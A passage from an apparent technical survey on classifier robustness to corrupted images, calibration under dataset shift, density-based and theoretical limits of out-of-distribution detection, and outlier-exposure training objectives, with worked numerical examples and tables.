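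Large-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness to corrupted inputs. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 55.0% under changed brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP's accuracy drops noticeably for most corruptions even at the lowest severity. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine everyday edits, including JPEG compression and changes in contrast. They judged the models generally non-robust because the edits altered the models' features and could lower the accuracy of classifiers that used them.

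Robustness also varies with the task among current models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measures corruption error relative to the weakest model on each test, rather than relative to AlexNet. On a general test, the best model's corruption error was 56–71% of the weakest model's, depending on the kind of corruption. On a harder reasoning test, the corruption errors of all models were between 85% and 102% of the weakest model's.

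High scores on ImageNet-C may also reflect familiarity with the corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large web image collections already contain blurry, noisy and compressed photographs. They therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur online. One turns the image into a mosaic by replacing each tile with a small picture of similar colour, and another covers the image with unrelated patches, like stickers. A large vision transformer pretrained on web-scale data sorted 99.8% of clean images correctly into 16 broad classes, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers.

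These distortions are hard for people too. In a laboratory test with 19 participants, the best models matched or beat the best human on most of them. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people outperformed the networks on nearly every distortion. The newer models have therefore probably gained some robustness to new kinds of distortion, in addition to learning common ones.

### Whether confidence keeps up with accuracy

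A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

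Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right, then makes 400 with an average confidence of 0.60 and gets 50% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful, because with ten equally common classes, a network that gives every class 10% for every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the classes apart.

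*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of corruption, each at five severities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption became more severe. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) over the 80 corrupted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
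|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

ECE does not show whether a network is too confident or too cautious, but the second row suggests that the CIFAR-10 network was mostly overconfident on corrupted images. Temperature scaling made it less confident, and this reduced its calibration error on those images. Even the scaled network, which was well calibrated on clean images, had a calibration error of 0.18 or more on a quarter of the corrupted versions. Corruption does lower confidence, as Kang and colleagues' cars illustrate, but it lowers accuracy more.

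Temperature scaling does not keep confidence calibrated on corrupted images, because developers choose the temperature on clean data. Suppose that a two-class network, after scaling, has a logit gap of 3 on a typical clean image. Its confidence is 0.95, and 95% of such predictions are correct. Under heavy noise, perhaps only 70% of the predictions with a gap of 3 are correct. To lower the confidence to 0.70, the developers would have to divide the gap by a further 3.5, but this would also lower the confidence on clean images to 0.70, far below their accuracy of 95%, so no single temperature suits both. Choosing the temperature is a small case of empirical risk minimisation, and clean validation images contain no information about how often the network errs on noisy ones.

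In one experiment, calibrating a network on clean data made its calibration on corrupted data worse. Ovadia and colleagues trained the network to predict clicks on advertisements, then replaced some of the categories in its input with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113.

Ensembles were the most reliable method for images, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensembles' benefit did not come simply from having more weights.

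Synthetic noise may not represent the changes a classifier encounters in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models for eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles were again better than single networks.

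Roschewitz and colleagues added texture photographs, about a tenth as many as the normal images, to the data they used for calibration. For single networks, this was the most effective addition, improving calibration under shift on every task, including medical tasks unrelated to textures. However, it often worsened calibration on normal data, and for ensembles it frequently worsened calibration under shift as well. These results are what one would expect if the textures simply lowered confidence everywhere, correcting overconfidence but making networks underconfident where their confidence was already right.

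### Training on corrupted images

Adding corrupted images to the training set works very well when the corruption is known. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, and each network outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned their vision transformer on the six new distortions, which raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

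Training on one corruption may not help with another, even a similar one. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person. Yet a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. They then trained two networks on every distortion except one of these two. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11–14%, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on it directly. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study in which fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types.

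The support argument applies to corruptions as well as to auxiliary outliers. Training on images with salt-and-pepper noise controls the classifier's output on those images, but its output on images with other kinds of noise still depends on inductive bias.

How far the lesson extends depends partly on similarity, which Mintun and colleagues measured. They describe each image transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to a network's features, $\phi(t)$. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

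$$d = \min_{a}\ \big\|\phi(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[\phi(c)]\big\|$$

where $a$ ranges over a large sample of the transformations used in training, and the expectation averages over random instances of the corruption. The formula uses the closest transformation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, a small share of images with impulse noise in the training data was enough for good accuracy on impulse noise.

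Mintun and colleagues compared 512 training schemes, each using a different subset of nine basic transformations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the distance between the training transformations and the corruption had a rank correlation with error above 0.6, but distance predicted error poorly for some corruptions, such as changed brightness. None of the basic transformations was a blur, but several shifted copies of an image laid over one another look like motion blur, and networks trained on such images did better on blurred ones. Excluding the test corruptions from training by name is therefore not enough to make a test fair.

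Mintun and colleagues next built a second benchmark from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, and made it as difficult as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows how many percentage points each scheme cut from the ordinary network's error on each benchmark.

| Training scheme | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
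| AutoAugment (learned mix of transformations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (images repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix (random chains of transformations, blended) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation scheme lost part of its advantage on the new benchmark. Patch Gaussian, the narrowest, lost nearly all of it. AugMix kept more than half, both alone and combined with DeepAugment, which distorts images by altering a network's internal representations. Varied schemes do better because they are more likely to include a distortion that resembles a new corruption. These results are averages, however, and the combined scheme cut the error by 31 points for one type of noise in the new benchmark and by about 2 for another.

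Pretraining on large collections may provide breadth in a similar way. Mintun and colleagues found that five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently perform worse on the new benchmark. One of them, pretrained on a huge set of loosely labelled photographs, had error rates of 38.1% and 39.2% on the two benchmarks. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) also cites later work in which fine-tuning pretrained models gave substantially more robustness than training from scratch. These results make the transfer failures of 2018 look less absolute, but the mosaics and stickers show that even web-scale training leaves gaps in robustness.

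### Ignoring a corruption and reporting it

If training succeeds completely and a classifier gives noisy images the same logits as clean ones, its output contains no sign of the noise. Similarly, a classifier that is equally accurate on noisy and clean images, and calibrated on both, must have the same average confidence on both.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech recognisers fit this pattern, since softmax confidence detected noise best where the noise caused more errors. Li and colleagues observe that developers deliberately make classifiers insensitive to some changes in the input. Convolutional layers reduce the effect of an object's position, and data augmentation trains the network to ignore changes in lighting or sharpness. Detecting those changes from the classifier's output therefore works against its design.

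The conflict arises only when the same output must both label the image and signal that it is noisy. A separate detector could measure the noise in the pixels, or in an early layer where it is still detectable, while the classifier still labels the image correctly.

Training a classifier to detect outliers can also make it less robust. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, which teaches the classifier to give near-uniform probabilities on a collection of other images. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy on images with covariate shift by over 10% and also lowered accuracy on normal images.

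Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to training the network to be uncertain on a large and varied set of inputs. A badly blurred cat may resemble some of the auxiliary outliers more than it resembles a clean cat. If the network has learned to produce nearly equal logits for such images, "cat" may no longer have the highest one. The result comes from one fairly small network and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ with other networks or outliers.

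Developers can avoid this loss of accuracy by using outliers only after training. When Roschewitz and colleagues added textures to the calibration data for temperature scaling, the network's predicted classes stayed the same, because dividing all logits by the same positive number does not change their order. But temperature scaling also leaves the network's features unchanged, so it cannot teach the network to recognise a new kind of outlier.

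### When flagging is preferable

Li and colleagues suggest that for mild covariate shifts, such as slightly noisy photographs or scans from another hospital, many users would rather have a correct answer than a warning. Flagging becomes preferable when the classifier is likely to be wrong and mistakes are serious. In Kang and colleagues' abstention experiment, for example, the reward was +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the probability of being correct is $p$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p - 4(1-p) > 0$, that is, when $p$ is above 0.8. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only −1, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

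Miscalibration can make a system answer when it should abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. If a classifier has a confidence of 0.85 on foggy images, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.25 points per answer, so the system answers. But if only 60% of those answers are correct, it loses an average of 1 point per answer.

Severe corruption can also remove the information that even a more robust classifier would need. *SwordBench* (2026) uses ImageNet-C to test methods of altering a network's image representations. It leaves out the highest severity level because the corruption often hides the object and makes classification impractical.

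Flagging corrupted inputs is also useful when someone can remove the cause of the corruption. If frost is forming on a camera lens, a warning lets an operator clean the lens while most of the classifier's labels are still correct. Without a separate detector, a robust classifier would give no sign of the frost until it started making mistakes.

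## What can be learned about outliers from normal data alone

A classifier models how the label depends on the input, and it learns about how common the input is only by accident. The natural remedy is to estimate the density of normal data, $p(x)$, with a separate model and flag inputs where it is low. Bishop proposed this in 1994 in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, which was concerned with neural networks used in industry whose owners could not show that the networks would stay reliable in routine use. The paper describes a procedure that measures how novel an input is without needing examples of outliers, and studies how a network's reliability depends on that novelty.

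### When outliers have the higher density

Deep generative models, neural networks that learn the distribution of their training data, later made it possible to estimate densities for photographs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that this did not solve the problem. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. For one simplified type of model, the paper's analysis implies the same ranking whatever its parameter values. The paper's explanation is that the models seem to capture low-level image statistics instead of content.

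Outliers can have a higher density than normal data even when the density model is perfect. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number independently follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for normal images and 0.5 for outliers, then the outliers' values tend to be closer to 0, where the density of normal data peaks. Under the true density of normal images, the average log-density per number is −1.42 for normal images and −1.04 for outliers. Over a whole image, the log-density of outliers is higher by about 1,150 on average, so nearly every outlier has a higher density than nearly every normal image.

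*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that likelihood falls as images become more complex, so simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. The paper corrects for this with an estimate of complexity, such as the image's size after ordinary compression. The likelihood can also be expressed as a size, the number of bits the model would need to compress the image. Suppose a model trained on photographs needs 9,000 bits for a photograph and 6,000 for a house number, while a general-purpose compressor needs 11,000 and 5,500. The model needs 2,000 fewer bits than the compressor for the photograph but 500 more for the house number, so the house number is the likelier outlier. The paper reports that this score matched or beat the best detectors of its time.

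### Typicality

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) attribute the failure of plain likelihood to a mismatch between the region of highest density and the typical set, where samples fall. In the Gaussian example, the image with the highest density is all zeros, which no normal image resembles. The length of a normal image, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is almost always within 2 of 55.4, while the outliers have lengths of about 28. Nalisnick and colleagues' test compares an input's likelihood with those usual for normal data and flags it if it is unusually high or unusually low. The test detected the outliers in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

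Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which quantity one measures. An image in which every value is 1 has a length of 55.4, which looks typical. But its average value is 1, which is far from typical, because the averages of normal images centre on 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.018. The image of zeros looks perfectly typical when judged by its average. A likelihood-based test removes the need to choose a quantity by hand, but it still relies on the density.

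Researchers also dispute whether typicality explains the failures. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), cited by Fang and colleagues, consider it implausible that relevant outliers lie where normal data have a high density, and argue that small errors in the estimated density are enough to explain the failures. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could look like a house number, the true density at a house number is zero, and a model that assigns it a high density is wrong. The Gaussian example shows that typicality could explain such failures, but not that it does so for photographs.

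### Density depends on the coordinates

A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on how the objects are measured. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 1 and 3 decimetres. Recorded by side, every tile has the same density, 0.5. Recorded by area, a tile with side $s$ has density $0.25/s$, which is 0.25 for the smallest tiles and 0.083 for the largest. A detector that flags low density would then rate the largest tiles as three times as unusual as the smallest, although the tiles are the same. This can also happen with images, because their brightness can be stored on more than one scale.

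The ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because switching from side to area divides both by the same factor, $2s$, which cancels. A detector needs this ratio, $p(x \mid \text{outlier})/p(x)$, but normal data provide only the denominator. Flagging low densities in effect assumes a constant numerator, meaning that outliers are spread evenly over the input space in whatever coordinates the developer used. The correction for complexity replaces that assumption with another by using the general-purpose compressor as a rough model of images from anywhere.

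### A worse model can be a better detector

Li and colleagues illustrate the missing numerator with normal data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A developer models the normal data as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and flags inputs far from $\mu$, where the modelled density is low. The best fit is $\mu = 0$. But the ratio of the outlier density to the normal density is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$, so the ideal detector would treat larger values as more suspicious and never flag very negative ones. Moving $\mu$ to the left brings the density detector closer to this ideal but makes the model fit the normal data less well.

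The table adds a second set of outliers with mean −2. The second column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model, $\mu^2/2$, which measures how badly the model fits.

| Model mean $\mu$ | Misfit | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |
| −10 | 50 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

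The wrong models do better only because their error happens to point away from the outliers. When the outliers are on the other side, the same error ruins detection. The correct model is the only one in the table that works in both cases, so the example gives developers no reason to prefer a bad density model. It does show that fitting normal data well and detecting outliers well are separate goals, and that the connection between them depends on where the outliers are.

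A better fit to normal data can also make outlier detection worse on real images. Li and colleagues modelled the features of an ImageNet classifier with one Gaussian per class, which is the model behind Mahalanobis distance. They gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The fit to normal data got worse at each step, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. In another test, they trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of faces and used CIFAR-10 as outliers. The models with the poorest fit were poor detectors, but past a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

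The Diffusion Transformer, a more modern generative model, had the same problem. It generates images by removing noise step by step, and its error at this task gives an approximate likelihood. A version trained on ImageNet detected nature photographs as outliers reasonably well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often restore noisy textures accurately without having trained on them, presumably because it had learned something about removing noise that applies to most images.

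What counts as an outlier also depends on the user. Li and colleagues imagine normal data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%, so a model that tracks breeds rates any dog as 100 times rarer than any cat. This rating is useless to someone who wants to detect other species. A model that recorded only "dog" or "cat" would rate the two equally, but the developer must already know which differences matter in order to choose that level of detail.

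### What it means for detection to be learnable

These failures concern particular methods, and a cleverer method might avoid them. Fang and colleagues therefore studied whether any algorithm can learn to detect outliers from normal data. They call a combination of a normal distribution and an outlier distribution a domain. The algorithm knows which domains are possible but not which one it faces. From a training set $S$ of $n$ normal examples, it has to choose a detector $A(S)$ from a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the detectors that a given network can represent. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

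$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every possible domain. The left-hand side is the average gap between the risk of the chosen detector and the lowest risk that any detector in $\mathcal{H}$ could reach. This gap has to shrink to zero, at a rate $\epsilon(n)$ that is the same for all domains. Since nobody knows the share of outliers, $\alpha$, in advance, Fang and colleagues also require the result to hold for every value of $\alpha$.

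In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for a guarantee of this form for any distribution. No such result is possible for outlier detection. If all domains are allowed, including those where normal data and outliers overlap, detection is unlearnable for every set $\mathcal{H}$ whose members disagree about at least one input.

The proof uses the fact that the risk of a fixed detector, $(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}} + \alpha R_{\text{out}}$, is a straight line when plotted against $\alpha$.

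1. The training set contains only normal examples, so the algorithm chooses its detector without any information about $\alpha$. The expected risk of its choice is therefore a straight line in $\alpha$.
2. If the algorithm succeeded for every $\alpha$, these lines would approach the lowest achievable risk as $n$ grew. A limit of straight lines is itself straight, so the lowest achievable risk would have to be a straight line too.
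3. Consider a domain in which every normal input and every outlier is the same image. A detector that accepts the image makes no errors when $\alpha = 0$, and one that flags it makes none when $\alpha = 1$. The lowest risk is zero at both ends, so a straight line between them would be zero throughout.
4. At $\alpha = 0.5$, however, every detector is wrong half the time. The lowest risk is not a straight line, so no algorithm can succeed.

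The domain in the proof is extreme, but any overlap causes the same problem if one available detector is perfect on the normal data and another is perfect on the outliers. Near outliers can overlap with normal data. For instance, a photograph may be so blurred that it could show either a known animal or an unknown one.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of reaching the best possible risk at every $\alpha$, but a detector can be useful without that guarantee. Some overlap between the distributions also does limited harm. In Li and colleagues' Gaussian example, the two distributions overlap along the whole line, yet when half the data comes from each, a detector that flags everything above 1 is wrong only 16% of the time.

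### Impossibility without overlap

Fang and colleagues then restricted the problem to domains in which the two distributions have disjoint supports, so no input can be both normal and an outlier. Each domain then has a perfect detector, but detection is still unlearnable if three conditions hold: $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension, for every input at least one detector in $\mathcal{H}$ flags it, and there is no limit to how many different inputs a detector in $\mathcal{H}$ can accept. A network of fixed size with continuous inputs normally meets all three. Fang and colleagues proved similar theorems for AUROC, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold.

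A fully connected ReLU network can be made large enough for outlier detection to be learnable in all domains where normal data and outliers don't overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The same condition applies when the network uses softmax confidence or energy as its score.

Digital images satisfy this condition, but that is of little practical help. A small colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so it can take about $10^{7398}$ forms. An algorithm could accept only the images it has seen, but it would then need to see nearly all the normal ones. Fang and colleagues also show that, when there is a single normal class, $\mathcal{H}$ must contain almost every possible way of dividing the inputs into accepted and flagged. They take this as an argument for large models, though no real network comes near such a capacity.

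Their positive results restrict the domains further:

- If only finitely many normal distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each normal distribution has a single detector that is close to the best for the normal data and for every outlier distribution that might accompany it.
- Detection is also learnable if an equal mixture of normal data and outliers has a density between fixed limits wherever inputs can occur. This also requires that the input space has a finite total size, and that $\mathcal{H}$ has limited capacity and contains a perfect detector for each domain.

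The first result assumes that there are few normal distributions, which developers who work with a fixed dataset may find easy to accept. Its more demanding condition is that a single detector must suit all the outliers that might turn up. The second result holds because it requires outliers to fill the space that normal data leave empty, so they cannot be confined to a tiny gap. Real images of new classes are unlikely to meet this condition literally, because they occupy only a minute part of the space of possible pixel values.

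Fang and colleagues regard the feasibility of detecting near outliers as an open question.

### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that this definition, which they call uniform learnability, requires a single sample size that suffices for every domain. Under their weaker notion, non-uniform learnability, the algorithm may keep drawing normal examples until it has enough. It must eventually stop and meet its target, but the number of examples may depend on the distribution and have no limit fixed in advance.

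The difference is clearest when normal data form many separate clusters. Suppose there are 3,000 isolated points, of which 2,000 are normal and 1,000 are outliers. A sample of 1,000 examples contains at most half of the normal points, and an algorithm cannot distinguish the rest from outliers. If half of all inputs are outliers, its average risk over the possible arrangements of normal points and outliers is at least 25%. A sample of 50,000 will contain nearly every normal point if all are equally common. But that sample would be too small for a similar domain with a million points, so no single sample size works for all such domains, even though some sample size is sufficient for each.

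Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the supports are disjoint and ask which further assumptions make detection learnable. "Bounded" in the table means that the developer knows a limit on the diameter of the normal data's support.

| Assumption beyond disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between the supports | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
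| A smooth density for normal data or for outliers | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
| A convex support for normal data | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| A convex support and a density for normal data | Yes | No, even if bounded |

Each "no" means that the assumption is not enough by itself. A narrower set of domains that satisfies it might still be learnable.

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

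Suppose the normal data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An algorithm given 1,000 examples cannot rule out that the normal data avoid some interval one millionth wide and that all the outliers are at a single point inside it. Even if normal data did fall in that interval, 1,000 examples would miss it 99.9% of the time. To guard against this case, the algorithm would have to flag the point. The same is true of almost every point between 0 and 1, so an algorithm that guards against every such case flags most of the normal data, and one that accepts the normal data risks accepting every outlier.

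Drawing more examples does not help, since there is always a narrower interval. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every algorithm has an expected risk of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on some domain with disjoint supports. With 10% outliers, this minimum is 9%, while a system that accepts everything has a risk of 10%. The same argument refutes a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work that detection is learnable if $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable in the ordinary sense and contains a detector close to the best on both normal data and outliers. In the counterexample, each detector accepts everything between 0 and 1 except one point, and the set of detectors has a VC dimension of only 1.

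### A minimum gap

If every outlier is farther than $\tau$ from all normal data, an algorithm can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an outlier, so its only errors are false alarms on normal inputs farther than $\tau$ from every training example. Developers can measure these errors on held-out normal data and keep collecting examples until the detector accepts, say, 95% of normal inputs, which is non-uniform learning in practice. Fang and colleagues likewise show that a nearest-neighbour detector works when there is a gap between normal data and outliers and the input space is closed and bounded.

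If the diameter of the normal data is at most $D$, a developer can also calculate in advance how many training examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space around the data into fewer than $M = (2\sqrt{d}\,D/\tau)^d$ small cubes, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The detector accepts a whole cube if it contains at least one training example. With $20M \ln(20M)$ examples, the false alarm rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence. If $D$ is ten times $\tau$, this is about 155,000 examples in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions $M$ alone is about $10^{18}$. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space and need far fewer examples than this, but the bound is too large to be useful to a developer who works with images.

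The larger difficulty is that the detector needs a gap between normal data and outliers. Two photographs of cats can differ in nearly every pixel, so a detector that works on pixels needs a large $\tau$ to accept new cats, and a large $\tau$ may also admit other animals. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may separate normal data and outliers in its features. That is plausible for far outliers, but the classifier that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats, leaving no gap. The developer also cannot learn the size of the gap from normal data, and so has to choose $\tau$ using some other knowledge of the outliers.

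### Smooth densities

A density $f$ is smooth in Garov and Chaudhuri's sense (Hölder continuous) if it satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$$

for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$, so that it cannot jump. If the density of normal data is smooth, it must be low near the outliers, because it is zero at the outliers themselves. With $C = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, for example, it is at most 0.1 within a distance of 0.05 from any outlier. An algorithm can then estimate the density and accept only the regions where it is high enough. It will flag some normal inputs at the thin edges of the distribution, but with more data it can lower the threshold and flag fewer.

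This is essentially Bishop's method with a guarantee. The objection about the unknown numerator does not apply here, because disjoint supports make the numerator zero wherever normal data occur. The density is still difficult to estimate accurately, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame this difficulty for the failures of deep generative models.

If the density of outliers is smooth instead, few outliers can lie very close to normal data, so an algorithm can accept small regions around its training examples. This rules out outliers concentrated at a single point, which made the general case impossible, but the developer has to assume smoothness without having seen any outliers.

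Smoothness and disjoint supports are also hard to combine. A Gaussian density is smooth, but its support is the whole space, so it overlaps with every outlier distribution. Photographs have the opposite problem if, as researchers often assume, they lie on a thin surface within the space of pixel values, because their distribution then has no density in that space. Adding a little Gaussian noise would give it a smooth density but also make its support the whole space. Treating vanishingly small probabilities as zero is reasonable, but the theorems do not cover that step.

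### Convex supports

If the support is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, an algorithm can safely accept everything that lies between its training examples. This works well in one dimension. For example, if a machine's temperature is normal anywhere within some range, a detector can accept all readings between the lowest and highest it has seen. After training on 99 independent normal readings from a continuous distribution, it will wrongly flag 2% of new normal readings on average.

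The method can fail even in two dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri describe normal data on a disc, with almost all the probability on the rim and a small share, say 1%, inside. The detector accepts the region between its examples. For any finite number of examples, this region is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so the detector accepts at most 1% of normal data. Requiring the normal data to have a density rules out this case, because the rim has no area and would therefore have zero probability. However, a distribution with a density can still be concentrated arbitrarily close to the rim, so no fixed sample size is enough for all such distributions.

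Assuming that normal data form a convex set may be reasonable for a few physical measurements that vary within limits. It is not reasonable for photographs, because averaging two pictures of cats produces an image like a double exposure, which is not a normal picture of a cat.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Both papers use definitions based on how an algorithm performs in the worst domain it could face, as if an opponent chose the outliers after studying the algorithm. Garov and Chaudhuri note that nobody chooses benchmark outliers this way, and they expect a theory of average cases to give more positive results. Such a theory would need to specify how likely each kind of outlier is, which is again information that normal data do not contain. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their own results fall short of explaining why detectors do as well as they do in practice.

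They also suggest giving the detector a batch of unlabelled inputs from actual use instead of one input at a time. A batch could help to estimate the share of outliers, for example. It would also contain some outliers, so the detector would no longer depend on normal data alone.

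## What a classifier learns when outliers are added to training

Developers can collect auxiliary outliers, such as photographs of objects outside the known classes, and add them to the normal training data. They then have to choose the output the network should learn to give for an outlier.

### Outlier exposure and the extra class

Outlier exposure (OE) keeps the $K$ known classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them when the input is an auxiliary outlier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

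$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log q_y(x)\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\tfrac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(x)\Big]$$

Here $q_k(x)$ is the network's probability for class $k$, $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{aux}}$ are the distributions of normal data and auxiliary outliers, and $w$ is the weight on the outliers. With four classes, the bracket in the second term is 3.46 if the network assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to an outlier, and falls to its minimum of 1.39 if it assigns 0.25 to each class. Hendrycks and colleagues set $w$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, which kept the effect on accuracy for normal data negligible. After training, inputs with low softmax confidence are flagged as outliers.

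The other standard recipe adds class $K+1$, for "none of these", and labels every auxiliary outlier with it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log q_y(x)\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{aux}}}\big[-\log q_{K+1}(x)\big]$$

The probability of the extra class can then serve directly as the outlier score. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for classifying plant diseases, calls this method a kind of upper bound on performance when developers know and label the outliers in advance. It also notes that adding a class to a network that has already been fine-tuned disrupts its features, so the researchers started again from pretrained weights.

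### The ideal solutions

Both losses can be minimised separately at each input $x$. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{aux}}(x)$ be the densities of normal data and auxiliary outliers at $x$, and let $p_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for a normal input at $x$. The derivation for outlier exposure has three steps.

1. The input contributes $p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_k p_k(-\log q_k) + w\,p_{\text{aux}}(x)\sum_k \frac1K(-\log q_k)$ to the expected loss.
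2. Collecting the terms gives a positive constant times $\sum_k t_k(-\log q_k)$, where $t_k = (1-r)\,p_k + r/K$ and
$$r(x) = \frac{w\,p_{\text{aux}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + w\,p_{\text{aux}}(x)}$$
3. This is the cross-entropy between $t$ and $q$, which is lowest when $q_k = t_k$.

The ideal network therefore outputs a mixture of the true class probabilities and $1/K$, with weight $r$ on $1/K$. If outliers are instead labelled as an extra class, the same steps give $q_{K+1} = r$ for that class and $q_k = (1-r)\,p_k$ for the known classes.

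Suppose $w$ is 1 and auxiliary outliers are a third as common as normal data at some image. Suppose also that a normal image there would be a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. Then $r$ is 0.25. Outlier exposure assigns "cat" a probability of 0.80 and "dog" 0.20, while the network with an extra class assigns "cat" 0.675, "dog" 0.075 and "none of these" 0.25.

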